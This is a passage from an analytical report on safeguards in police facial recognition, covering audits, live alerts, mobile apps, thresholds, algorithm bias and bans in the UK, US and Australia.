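Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". The proposed regulator could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, but the Home Office describes this as a step for extreme cases. Such an order would do little for someone arrested after a careless check. Maryland's law lets a court exclude evidence in an individual case, and the risk of losing a conviction may influence a detective more than the remote possibility of a court order against the whole force.

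One advantage of a code is that the government can usually change it more easily than an act. Researchers still don't know how much blind checking would help trained police analysts, so it would be unwise to fix every detail in a statute. Parliament could use the act to require that two trained people check each match, the second without knowing the first's answer, and use the code to explain how forces should do this. An act that required only "human review" would allow the present arrangement to continue and would let an officer check his own search.

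## Are the rules followed?

Some officers in England and Wales act on a face search without enough other evidence, and police keep too few records to show how often. In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective searches. It published its findings a year later in *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*.

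HMICFRS had earlier urged police to run more facial recognition searches than the 250,000 or so they made in 2024. It also sees a privacy advantage, because police who can search a database have less need to publish people's pictures in media appeals.

According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a face search, but some junior officers didn't know that a result was only intelligence. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

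Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that other investigators made some enquiries before acting on a match, but too few. An officer told only to corroborate a match can make one phone call and claim to have complied. Detroit's rule is harder to satisfy because it specifies that a photo lineup isn't enough.

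A "small number" of cases is hard to interpret without knowing how many leads officers acted on. Biometric Update reports that forces often lacked the information to evaluate their own searches. Poor records also make it hard to interpret the finding that inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. To establish that, somebody would have to trace an arrest back through the officer's decision and the visual check to the original candidate list. Without records of those steps, it is hard to tell whether an arrest began with a biased algorithm or a careless officer.

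Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch objects that police "aren't even logging" their use of face searches, so people could become suspects without any record of why. Police must log some of this use, because the requests have been counted. But her objection is fair in one respect, since a count doesn't show why an analyst picked one face from a list or what the officer did with the name.

### The officer who decides may know least

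Operators of the national database need training and a licence, but the investigating officers who act on their leads may have neither. Inspectors found that most training was for operators and that less experienced investigators are more likely to request a search, so many leads go to the officers least prepared to judge them.

Dividing the work can contribute to this. Once a force has trained a few specialists, its managers may feel they have dealt with training. In the shop case, the operator knows that the still was blurred and that she rejected 11 other faces before settling on one. The investigating officer, a year into the job, gets an email from a licensed colleague with a single name. He knows less than she does about how weak the lead is, and has more reason to trust it than if he had scrolled through the wrong faces himself.

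An officer who did both jobs would at least have seen those faces, although he would find it harder to give up a match he had chosen. A force can keep the jobs separate and still avoid the problem by training investigators or by having the operator explain what is doubtful about each lead. HMICFRS wants national training programmes for investigators to include guidance on face searches by 30 June 2027, and robust, mandatory training to be in place by the end of that year.

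Experience checking leads may matter as well as knowledge of the software. A detective who couldn't explain a similarity score may still avoid a bad arrest because she has spent years checking names from informants and anonymous callers. This habit could partly explain the difference that inspectors saw between experienced and inexperienced investigators. If so, an hour's lesson on algorithms would help a new detective less than a supervisor who asks what else connects the suspect to the crime.

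### What database users told the Home Office

Some people with access to the database also misunderstand its results. In a survey of 779 Police National Database users that the Home Office published at the same time as the inspection, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identification. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, though some of them may have been trained earlier.

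The survey was not open to investigators who send in a picture and get back a name without using the database themselves, so its respondents were not typical arresting officers. Since most training is for operators, those investigators might well have given worse answers.

Only 13% of eligible users replied, which implies that there were about 6,000 of them (779 / 0.13). Users interested in facial recognition may have been more likely to reply, and they probably know more about it than their colleagues. The survey may also have attracted people with a complaint about their training. A third of respondents misunderstood the rule, but the share among all users could be higher or lower. Even if everyone who didn't reply understood the rule, about 260 people with access to the database did not, and any of them could pass on a lead as though it were proof.

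### Most forces couldn't show that they had audited their searches

National rules require each force to audit 1% of its face search records. LBC reports what HMICFRS found in the returns that the National Police Chiefs' Council collected. The groups add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales.

| What the force did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of files | 2 |
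| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the national database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Two forces did what the rule required and ten did more. Some of the 22 may also have audited enough files but not completed the paperwork, so the number that did enough could be anywhere from 12 to 34. The other nine had nobody in a position to do the audit.

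Bot Mutiny reports that auditors found problems with some users' probe images, which were blurred or showed several faces. An audit of searches is well suited to finding such problems, because every search has a probe image. It is much worse at finding arrests made without corroboration, because most searches never produce a lead.

At each of the two forces that made over 25,000 requests in a year, a 1% audit would cover about 250 files. Suppose that leads were as rare as in Scotland, where 1.5% of searches of the national database produced one. If the auditor chose the files at random, they would include about

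250 × 0.015 ≈ 4 leads.

Now suppose that officers acted on one lead in ten without corroborating it. The chance that the four leads would include at least one of these cases is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, or 34%.

The audit would miss the problem about two times in three, even at the forces that run the most searches. A force that made 900 searches would audit nine files, with an 87% chance that none contained a lead.

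English forces may get more leads per search than Police Scotland, which would make their audits more effective. But they could improve the audits with less work by choosing some files only from the leads. If one lead in ten were again uncorroborated, a random sample of 50 leads would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one such lead, and it would need a fifth as many files.

The auditor would also have to follow each lead as far as the officer's decision. A file that ends with an email containing a name can show that the operator did her job properly, but not whether the officer did his. HMICFRS has recommended a review of the audit requirements by 30 June 2027, which would be a good opportunity to extend them to include the officer's decision. The review could also cover searches of forces' local databases, which an audit of the national database would presumably miss.

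### Greater Manchester and Scotland

An auditor also needs a rule to compare the records with, and some forces haven't written one. In *Facial recognition in policing*, the data protection regulator (the ICO) describes the results of its five police audits as mixed, with "significant improvements" still needed.

Greater Manchester Police received only "limited" assurance for its retrospective searches because it had no policy and had not defined roles, according to Biometric Update. The force made 5,290 searches of the national database in 2023–24, or about 100 a week, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports. If a detective seeking an arrest also chose the matching face, an auditor could not cite a local rule that the detective had broken.

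A missing policy doesn't prove that people did the work badly, since a small team may have kept the search and the decision apart out of habit. But a habit is easily lost when staff leave, and a new detective can't look it up.

West Yorkshire Police did better, receiving "reasonable" assurance from the regulator for its retrospective searches. HMICFRS also praised FaceReveal, the software the force uses to manage and analyse face search cases. An English force can evidently keep useful records with the technology it already has.

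The regulator made 107 recommendations across its audits, and the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. The regulator wants all British forces to keep comprehensive logs of their facial recognition use, audit it internally and set standards for image quality. Better logs would help an auditor check both a detective's work and the force's compliance with data protection law.

The published results are less useful to outsiders. For South Wales and Gwent, the executive summary gave only each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective searches, Computer Weekly reports. Readers can't tell whether any of the recommendations concerned the person who checks the faces. The audits also test compliance with data protection law, and a force could have the required documents in place while its analysts repeatedly mistook lookalikes for matches.

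Police Scotland had a similar gap in its rules. In 2025 the Biometrics Commissioner and the Scottish police inspectorate repeated an earlier recommendation that the force write its own policy on searches of the national database and the UK Child Abuse Image Database. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that the two bodies also asked the force to assess whether its staff needed training and to collect better data on how well the searches worked. The force's count of its leads doesn't show how many named the right person or what officers did before acting on them.

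The Scottish review and the English inspection both found that police were also breaking rules about the gallery. In 2012 the High Court ruled that police must delete certain custody photographs, but the national database still holds many of them. Computer Weekly reports that the Scottish commissioner puts the number in the hundreds of thousands, while Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in 2023 that it was probably several million.

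Each of these pictures gives the software another chance to return an innocent person. With the false match rate of one in a million used in the first section, three million of them would add an average of

3,000,000 × 0.000001 = 3 wrong candidates per search.

Separating the operator from the analyst doesn't help with this. The analyst may reject all three, but if she accepts one, police will investigate somebody whose photograph should not have been in the database.

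### Arrests without other evidence in the United States

The United States has no national police inspectorate, so the nearest equivalent to an inspection is a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025. The Post started with 75 police departments but could examine only the 23 with detailed records. In 15 of the 23, police had arrested people after a face search without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

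The 65% is the share of departments that made arrests on a face search alone, not the share of their arrests. A department could have done this once or every week. The figure also doesn't show how many of the people arrested were innocent, because someone arrested on a face search alone may still be guilty. Some of the arrests may not have broken any local rule, since departments such as Fargo's had no written policy.

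The other 52 departments leave a wide range of possibilities. If none of them had made such an arrest, the share of all 75 would be

15 / 75 = 20%.

If all of them had, it would be

(15 + 52) / 75 ≈ 89%.

The 23 departments with detailed records may look worse than the rest, because such records sometimes come to light when a bad arrest leads to a lawsuit. The opposite is also possible, since a department that keeps poor records may be careless in other ways. Even at the lowest possible figure, one in five of the departments had made at least one arrest of this kind.

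### What an auditor needs to see

To find out where a search went wrong, an auditor has to reconstruct what each person knew when they made their decision. The final case file is a poor guide, because by the time it is written everybody knows the suspect's name and has an explanation for choosing him. The system should therefore keep each person's original record, even if they later change it.

The times in the records matter as much as the contents. Suppose the log shows that the second analyst in the shop case opened her colleague's report at 3.05 pm, five minutes before she recorded that the ears match. Her check wasn't blind, even if she ticked a box marked "independent review". If the investigating officer first looked for the suspect's phone records on the day after the arrest, he can't claim them as a reason for the arrest.

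| Decision | What police should keep | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The officer requests a search | Original footage, chosen frame, any edits, and the wording of the request | An unsuitable picture, or a request that steered the analyst towards a suspect |
| The operator runs it | Time, software version, gallery, threshold and full candidate list, with ranks and scores | Repeated searches with different frames or settings until a useful face appeared |
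| Each analyst compares the faces | What the analyst could see, the features noted before and after seeing the candidate, and the verdict | Whether the second check was blind, and how often the analysts disagreed |
| An analyst passes on a lead | The exact message and any warnings | Doubts that never reached the officer |
| The officer decides what to do | Evidence for and against, where each item came from and when, and who approved the decision | An arrest that rested only on resemblance |
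| The case ends | The outcome, and any later discovery that the person was innocent | Which analysts' leads tend to be wrong, and which officers act on them too quickly |

The software can record most of the operator's work automatically. The officer's reasons take more effort to write down, but only a small share of searches reach the stage where an officer has to give them. The auditor needs access to the officer's case file as well as the search log, and should not report to anyone who took part in the case.

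Police also need to record the leads they drop. If an officer rings the candidate's employer, learns that he was at work and rules him out, the officer has done well to catch the analyst's mistake. A force that keeps files only on arrests would never find out about the mistake or the officer's check.

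## What happens when one officer does all three jobs?

In live and mobile searches, police have only seconds or minutes to act on a match, so one officer may compare the faces and decide what to do, and sometimes run the search as well. That officer has an advantage over an analyst looking at old footage, because the person who was matched is there and can answer questions. Detectives who run their own searches after a crime have time to get a second opinion, but their software doesn't require one.

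### Who decides after a live alert?

Dorset Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a typical British arrangement, and Devon & Cornwall Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes almost the same roles. In Dorset, an officer of at least superintendent rank authorises each deployment and the make-up of its watchlist. Staff finalise the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the deployment. The Silver Commander, who runs the operation, must make sure the watchlist pictures are recent and clear.

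When a passer-by scores above 0.64 against somebody on the list, the software shows both pictures and the score to an operator. The operator can dismiss the alert or pass it to an engagement officer, who makes the final decision on whether to approach the person. The Silver Commander can stop the whole deployment but has no stated role in judging individual alerts.

The policy has two checks, but its glossary gives the comparison to the engagement officer, "supported, as needed" by the operator, so one officer could apparently make the comparison alone. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) lets either the operator or the engagement officer review an alert and decide whether to act. In a document published by the UK Parliament, a single officer decides whether an alert is reasonable, whether to approach the person and what to do next.

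Even with two people, the second check isn't blind, because the engagement officer knows that the operator did not dismiss the alert. Both also have to hurry, because someone walking at 1.4 metres per second is 42 metres away after half a minute. The experiments on face matching found that people rely more on the software when they are short of time.

Talking to the person partly replaces the missing check. British Transport Police forbid staff to act on an alert alone and expect them to take account of how the conversation goes. A passer-by can give a name, show a bank card or turn out to be much taller than the wanted man. But this works only if the officer is willing to accept such evidence. Police in Reno arrested Jason Killinger even though he had a driving licence in his own name.

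An officer also has less to establish after a live alert than after a lead from old footage. If a court has already issued a warrant for someone, the officer only has to confirm that this is the same person. However, Dorset's watchlists can also include suspects, and a mistaken retrospective search could put an innocent man among them. The camera would then correctly match him in the street, and Dorset would record a "confirmed true alert", because its definition requires only that the person stopped is the person in the watchlist picture.

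### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition from June to October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. Western Australia Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* lists the final results as 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The force puts its error rate at 0.00065%, the share of scanned faces that set off an incorrect alert.

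That percentage measures how likely the camera is to pick out a commuter by mistake. An officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. The table gives both figures, using early data from Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* and interim data from Eurasia Review.

| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts as a share of faces | Wrong alerts as a share of alerts |
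|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | Over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| First three months | Over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

As a share of alerts, the final error rate is almost 5,000 times higher than the published one, but it is still low. About 97 alerts in 100 were right, whereas most of the faces on a retrospective candidate list are wrong. One reason for the difference is that the watchlist held around 4,000 people, while the British national database holds millions of pictures.

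The outcome depends heavily on the software's settings. Dorset accepts up to one false alert per 1,000 people scanned, although it expects to do much better. At that rate, the Australian cameras would have produced about

1,380,882 × 0.001 ≈ 1,381 wrong alerts.

With the same 283 correct alerts, 83% of all alerts would have been wrong, so a force could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1% while its officers were mostly approaching the wrong people.

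The published totals don't show how many of the nine people officers stopped, how long they held them, or how many people on the list walked past unnoticed. The trial led to 122 arrests, and officers also spoke to 146 registered sex offenders. Correct alerts therefore often led to a conversation rather than an arrest, which fits the force's rule that an alert alone is not grounds to arrest anyone or use police powers.

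An accurate system can make the human check harder, because people are more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches are rare. With nine wrong alerts in 100 deployments, an officer would see one about every 11 deployments.

### Measuring the human check

Dorset plans to measure false alerts both before and after the operator has dismissed some of them. Suppose 20,000 people walk past and the software raises ten false alerts, of which the operator dismisses seven. The two rates would be

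10 / 20,000 = 0.05% before the operator's check, and

3 / 20,000 = 0.015% after it.

The difference is meant to show what the operator contributes. But nobody speaks to the people whose alerts the operator dismisses, so the force has only the operator's judgement that those alerts were false. An operator who wrongly dismissed an alert for a wanted man would appear to have caught a mistake by the software.

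Dorset Police can already put staff on a special "blue" watchlist and have them walk past the camera to find out how often the software recognises them. The force could also record how often operators dismiss these correct alerts. To test whether operators notice a wrong alert, it could include staff who are not on the list but resemble someone who is.

Real alerts are difficult to review afterwards because the force deletes the biometric data within 24 hours after the deployment ends. It deletes video within 31 days unless an investigation or complaint requires it, and the report on the deployment is typically due within the same 31 days. A reviewer could therefore receive the report just as the video is deleted. Quick deletion protects the privacy of everyone who walked past, so a sensible compromise would be to review a few alerts, including dismissed ones, on the day of the deployment.

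The report goes to the authorising officer, who may also have been the Silver Commander. If so, the same officer runs the operation and reviews it. The College of Policing, which issues national guidance, tells chief officers to keep their oversight of live facial recognition separate from operational decisions and the people who make them.

### Searches on an officer's phone

The roles merge more completely in an officer-initiated search. Under South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Policy document for the overt use of Operator Initiated Facial Recognition (OIFR)* (2024), an officer must first try to identify a person by less intrusive means. If that fails, the officer turns on a body-worn camera, chooses which database to search and records why the search is necessary. The officer then photographs the person, crops the picture and submits it.

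The app returns up to six candidates who score above 0.66, or none. The same officer compares the faces, decides whether one is a match and chooses what to do. A senior officer oversees use of the app in general, but the policy doesn't require anyone else to look at individual results.

Under the policy, the software's result counts as a match only when the officer comes to believe that the person is the one in the database picture. A possible match should lead to further checks of police records, which can reveal a tattoo or a date of birth to ask about. But the officer who has just picked the face also decides whether the answers fit.

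Talking to the person is a weaker safeguard here than after a live alert, because officers use the app on people who can't or won't identify themselves, or whom they don't believe. *Police use of facial recognition* describes one success in which police found a man in an insecure property and suspected that he had given false details. The app matched him to someone wanted for 13 years under a European Arrest Warrant. If the app had returned a lookalike instead, a truthful denial would have sounded false to officers who already suspected him of lying.

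The two forces recognise that the app could disproportionately affect people who may not understand an officer's questions, such as children, foreign nationals and people with learning difficulties. These people may also find it hardest to correct a wrong match. Police can also use the app on someone who is unconscious. They once used it on a barely conscious man who had jumped from a bridge, and passed his medication details to the ambulance crew. Identifying him quickly could have saved his life, but a wrong match could have given the crew somebody else's medical information.

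The body-worn camera lets a supervisor examine the encounter later. But the app doesn't keep the photograph after the search, so a reviewer would have to compare the candidates with a face from the video instead.

BBC News' *New app lets police identify suspects in the street* reports that 70 officers tested the facial recognition app before its launch. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch told the BBC that it "creates a dangerous imbalance" between the public's rights and police powers. Peters reports in *South Wales and Gwent police roll out facial recognition app* that more than 500 officers have since trained to use it. In its first few months, the app led to ten arrests in South Wales, while six searches in Gwent produced three matches. Those numbers are too small to establish an error rate, even if someone had checked every result.

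In London, a hundred officers are to test the same approach with an app for six months, according to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*. The Metropolitan Police limits the app to trained officers in frontline and custody roles. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the force argues that quick identification avoids detaining people for longer than necessary. If the match is right, that benefits someone who would otherwise go to a police station.

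### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares an officer's photograph of a person with pictures in government databases. As in Wales, the officer who takes the photograph also reads the result and acts on it. ICE and the police in Wales seem to differ in how much weight they give that result.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media in 2025 that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. He said an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. This is a critic's account of what officials told him, not the text of an instruction to officers.

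The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has defended the app as lawful and said it uses a high matching threshold. But a high threshold doesn't help someone who has already been mismatched and has the document to prove it. If Thompson is right, ICE has given up the main advantage of having the person present.

### Detectives who run their own searches

Some face search tools let a detective upload a still and scroll through the results without involving anyone else. This is convenient in a small department with no analyst, but it means the person choosing a face already has a theory about who committed the crime.

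In other forces, someone other than the investigating officer reviews the search results. At Gwent Police, an operator searches more than 600,000 images, typically looks through the top 200 results and tells the investigating officer about any match. At the Metropolitan Police, a trained user assesses the ranked candidates and decides whether to send one to the officer in the case. In both forces, the person choosing the face can do so without knowing whom the detective suspects.

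Suppose the detective in the shop case searches the Gwent gallery personally and thinks that the thief is a local man with a conviction for theft. If one picture in 50 shows somebody like that, and if looks have nothing to do with convictions or addresses, the top 200 will contain about

200 / 50 = 4

people who fit the theory. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%.

The detective is almost certain to find a candidate who looks something like the thief and has the right background, even if the thief isn't in the gallery. With a list of six candidates, the chance falls to about 11%. Searching with several stills raises the chance again, because each search brings up new faces.

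Local knowledge can help, since the thief may well be a local man with a record. But a detective who chooses a candidate partly for his record can't then count the record as separate evidence against him.

Public face search engines make it even easier for a detective to search alone, because they don't require access to a police database. The Metropolitan Police said in reply to a 2024 freedom of information request that they have an internal policy on officers' use of these services. A rule that every search must go through a trained operator would achieve little if detectives could use a public website instead.

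### Can somebody else still check?

A remote analyst could receive the two pictures from a live alert without the score or the reason police want the person. The workload would be small, since the Australian trial averaged about three alerts per deployment. An engagement officer could keep the passer-by in sight while waiting for the analyst's answer.

Giving the analyst a veto could do more harm than good, though. Suppose the analyst accepted 20% of wrong faces and 85% of right ones, the rates used earlier to estimate the value of a second check. Applied to the Australian alerts, a veto would have blocked

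9 × 0.80 ≈ 7 wrong alerts and

283 × 0.15 ≈ 42 correct ones.

A skilled analyst with clear pictures should do better. But when the software is usually right, even a good analyst can reject more correct matches than wrong ones. The analyst's doubts would be more useful if they changed how the officer approaches the person. The officer could ask for a name without suggesting one, and check identification before deciding whether to detain anyone.

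In a mobile search, the officer is already with the person, so waiting a minute for a remote opinion does little harm unless there is an emergency. That opinion would be most valuable when the person can't speak. If the person needs urgent treatment, the officer could give the ambulance crew the name immediately, but tell them that it came from a face match and that a colleague is still checking it.

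Small departments could send their searches to a regional unit, as agencies in Indiana do. The unit should receive the picture without the detective's theory of the case. Detectives should also lose their own access to the software, because otherwise they could search again when the unit finds nobody. The unit can still only check whether the faces match, so the detective has to look for other evidence.

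For recorded footage, a force could also forbid officers to approach or arrest a candidate until a colleague had compared the faces, except in an emergency. The rule would have to require the comparison, not just a waiting period. Robert Dillon's case sat untouched for six months, and nobody checked the match in that time.

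## What does dividing the work cost, and would another safeguard do better?

Dividing the work takes police staff time, causes some delay and loses some correct matches. Other safeguards can remove errors that a second analyst would miss, but with most of them police still need someone to compare the faces and someone to look for other evidence. A ban on face searches removes that need, but police also lose the correct leads.

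### Staff, delay and lost matches

A second analyst for every British search would be cheaper than it sounds. Forces make more than 300,000 requests a year. In 2024 about 56% of searches returned a potential match, according to the police documents that Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe. If a second analyst spent ten minutes on each of those searches, the work would take

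300,000 × 0.56 × 10 minutes = 28,000 hours a year.

That is about 18 full-time analysts for the whole country, if each works 1,600 hours a year. If each search took an hour, it would be 105. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that Detroit paid $300,000 to settle one wrongful arrest claim. That sum would probably pay for an extra examiner for several years.

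Dividing the work is harder in a small department, where the only trained person may also be the detective. A second analyst there would have little to do and get little practice. In Michigan, an approved local agency can ask a trained state police examiner to run the search, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. But the state police also let approved agencies search arrest photographs themselves, so a small department doesn't have to use the state's examiners.

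Delay matters less in most cases. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes with a face search and around 14 days without one. Even if a second analyst took a whole day, police would still be about 13 days ahead. Some cases can't wait that long. South Wales Police used a face search to help arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. For cases this urgent, a force would need a second analyst on call.

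The loss of correct matches is more serious. In the earlier calculation, requiring two blind analysts to agree lost 58 of the 383 correct matches that one analyst kept, but adding a third to settle disagreements brought the total above 383. A force can therefore avoid the loss by paying for more staff.

### Detroit's falling search counts

Police may also respond to stricter rules by searching less. Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. BridgeDetroit reports 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. (The police presentation cited earlier gives slightly different figures for 2023 and 2024.)

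The department attributes the fall in searches to the rules it adopted in August 2024 after its settlement with Robert Williams. Those rules may well have helped, but the fall began earlier. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 58 searches between January and July 2024. They ran 28 in the whole year, so even if all 28 came before August, the rate had at least halved before the new rules. By then Detroit required two commanders to approve an arrest based on a lead, and the lawsuits may have made detectives more cautious.

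Serious crime was falling too. CBS News' *Detroit officials report historic drop in homicides, violent crimes in city* gives preliminary 2025 figures of 165 homicides, down from 203, and 77 carjackings, down from 142. If searches had fallen as steeply as carjackings, police would have run about 15 in 2025. Less crime could explain part of the drop from 28 searches to nine, but probably not all of it.

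The count also doesn't show whether crimes went unsolved. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often a face search led to an arrest or conviction. Detectives may have found the same suspects through witnesses and phone records, or not found them at all. To find out, somebody would have to compare how often police solved similar cases before and after the change.

The single lead in 2025 is also hard to interpret because police ran only nine searches that year. In 2020, 60% of 115 searches produced a possible match, and in 2023 and 2024 combined the rate was 43%. Even if the rate had stayed at 43%, nine searches would have produced one lead or none about 5% of the time. Examiners may have become stricter, or the pictures may have been worse, but the drop could also be due to chance. Police had run seven of the nine searches by mid-September, six without a match,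 according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025).

### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold removes weak resemblances before any analyst sees them. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the national database's algorithm was more likely to return wrong faces in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then briefly imposed a higher threshold. Biometric Update reports that, according to inspectors, the council returned to a lower setting in November 2024, though Wilding and Boffey's account suggests this happened a little earlier.

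The National Physical Laboratory used its own test pictures to measure the drawbacks of each setting. The last three columns cover searches for people who weren't in the gallery.

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the gallery | Wrong face returned, everyone | Wrong face returned, Black women | Wrong face returned, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
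| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

On these figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 looks well worthwhile, because it removes more than nine-tenths of the searches that return a wrong face and loses fewer than two right matches in 100. But when police used a higher threshold, the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

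The test pictures were clear, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred still can score poorly even against the right person, so a threshold that loses few correct matches in a laboratory may exclude many real offenders. But many of the lost results were probably wrong faces, which the change was supposed to remove. Wilding and Boffey give no breakdown of the lost results, so it is impossible to judge whether the council was right to reverse the change.

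Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". That is a fair question about this decision, though it may be too pessimistic about better software. Outsiders had little chance to ask it at the time. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). DIGIT reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

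A strict threshold also produces unequal results. At 0.90, the old algorithm found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects. It would miss Black offenders more often at that setting, and a looser setting would put more innocent Black women on candidate lists.

### Replacing the algorithm

Better software could ease this trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports results for the replacement algorithm, made by Idemia, on the same pictures. The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. At thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, it also returned nobody when the person was absent. With this algorithm, police using clear pictures and a small gallery wouldn't have to choose between missing offenders and returning innocent people.

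Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a looser setting, 8.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29 who were not in the database returned a wrong face, compared with 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. At a very strict setting, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The Home Office's claim that the software has no bias is therefore true only at certain settings. According to its *Summary* of the Idemia test, police can consider changing the national settings later "as a matter of operational policy". A future complaint about lost leads could prompt them to lower the settings again.

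Even if the settings don't change, the test doesn't measure how well the software works with blurred stills or a gallery of many millions of pictures. No algorithm can find an offender who isn't in the gallery, or detect that a thief's identity card shows somebody else's face. Better software should still give an analyst fewer wrong faces to reject, which adding a second analyst can't do.

### Limiting which searches police may run

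A minimum standard for pictures would prevent some errors by excluding the blurred and crowded frames that auditors found in British searches. Even in the laboratory's test of the old algorithm, a small face in the background sometimes caused a false recognition. Cropping the picture can solve that problem, but nothing can restore detail that the camera didn't record.

Refusing blurred pictures would prevent a search in some cases, where police have no other picture. But a high threshold would then miss the right person less often, because that person scores higher in a clear picture. Police might have lost fewer useful matches in 2024 if they had made both changes together.

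Limiting searches to serious offences would produce fewer wrong leads because police would run fewer searches, and it would keep searches for the crimes where a correct lead matters most. It wouldn't make any search more accurate. British forces have searched for suspects in mail theft and anti-social behaviour, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Ending such searches would spare some innocent people a visit from the police, but it wouldn't have helped Porcha Woodruff, whom police suspected of carjacking. People wrongly accused of serious crimes can also spend longer in jail.

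Judicial approval before a search mainly prevents unjustified searches, not mistaken matches. Liberty's response to the Home Office consultation on a new legal framework supports banning live facial recognition unless there is serious need and independent authorisation. That makes sense for cameras that scan everyone in a street, where much of the harm is to privacy. In a search after a crime, a judge is more likely to catch a mistaken match when police apply for an arrest warrant, if the officer discloses the evidence against the match.

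### Banning face searches

On 6 February 2026, Milwaukee's police chief announced a ban on all use of facial recognition by the department. The department had disclosed in April 2025 that it asked other agencies to run searches for it. At a hearing the day before the ban was announced, an inspector told the city's Fire and Police Commission that this was still happening "as needed". The department had no internal procedures for these requests, according to *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026).

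This borrowing had separated the search from the decision to act, but Milwaukee had no written procedures for handling the results. A ban removes the need for those procedures. It is also easier to audit than a rule about independent evidence, because any search breaks it and nobody has to judge whether an officer investigated enough. But at least one commissioner hadn't known that the borrowing continued, so somebody would still need to check that it had stopped. The ban also came too late for earlier suspects. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that cases involving past searches were still in the courts in September.

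Milwaukee's police union argues that taking away an investigative tool puts residents and officers at greater risk, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. It would prefer oversight and safeguards to a ban. The Michigan State Police warn that without the software, examiners would have to compare images manually, which would be slow and costly. Both concerns are plausible, but neither organisation estimates how many crimes would go unsolved.

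Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Milwaukee commission that the potential benefits were unproven and the risks real. Her view has some support in Britain, where inspectors found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements". But with poor records, the benefit could be large or small, and the search for Craig Walters seems to have helped. A ban would also make police rely more on witnesses and public appeals, which can lead to wrongful arrests too.

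| Safeguard | Error it mainly removes | Error it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second analyst | One analyst's mistake in comparing faces | Lookalikes that fool both analysts | Staff and some right matches |
| Higher threshold | Weak resemblances | Close lookalikes | Right matches from poor pictures |
| Better algorithm | Wrong faces that the old software ranked highly | Offender absent, or wrong person in the picture | New software and testing |
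| Picture standard | Guesses from missing detail | Lookalikes in clear pictures | Cases with only a poor picture |
| Offence limit | All search errors in minor cases | All search errors in serious cases | Leads in minor cases |
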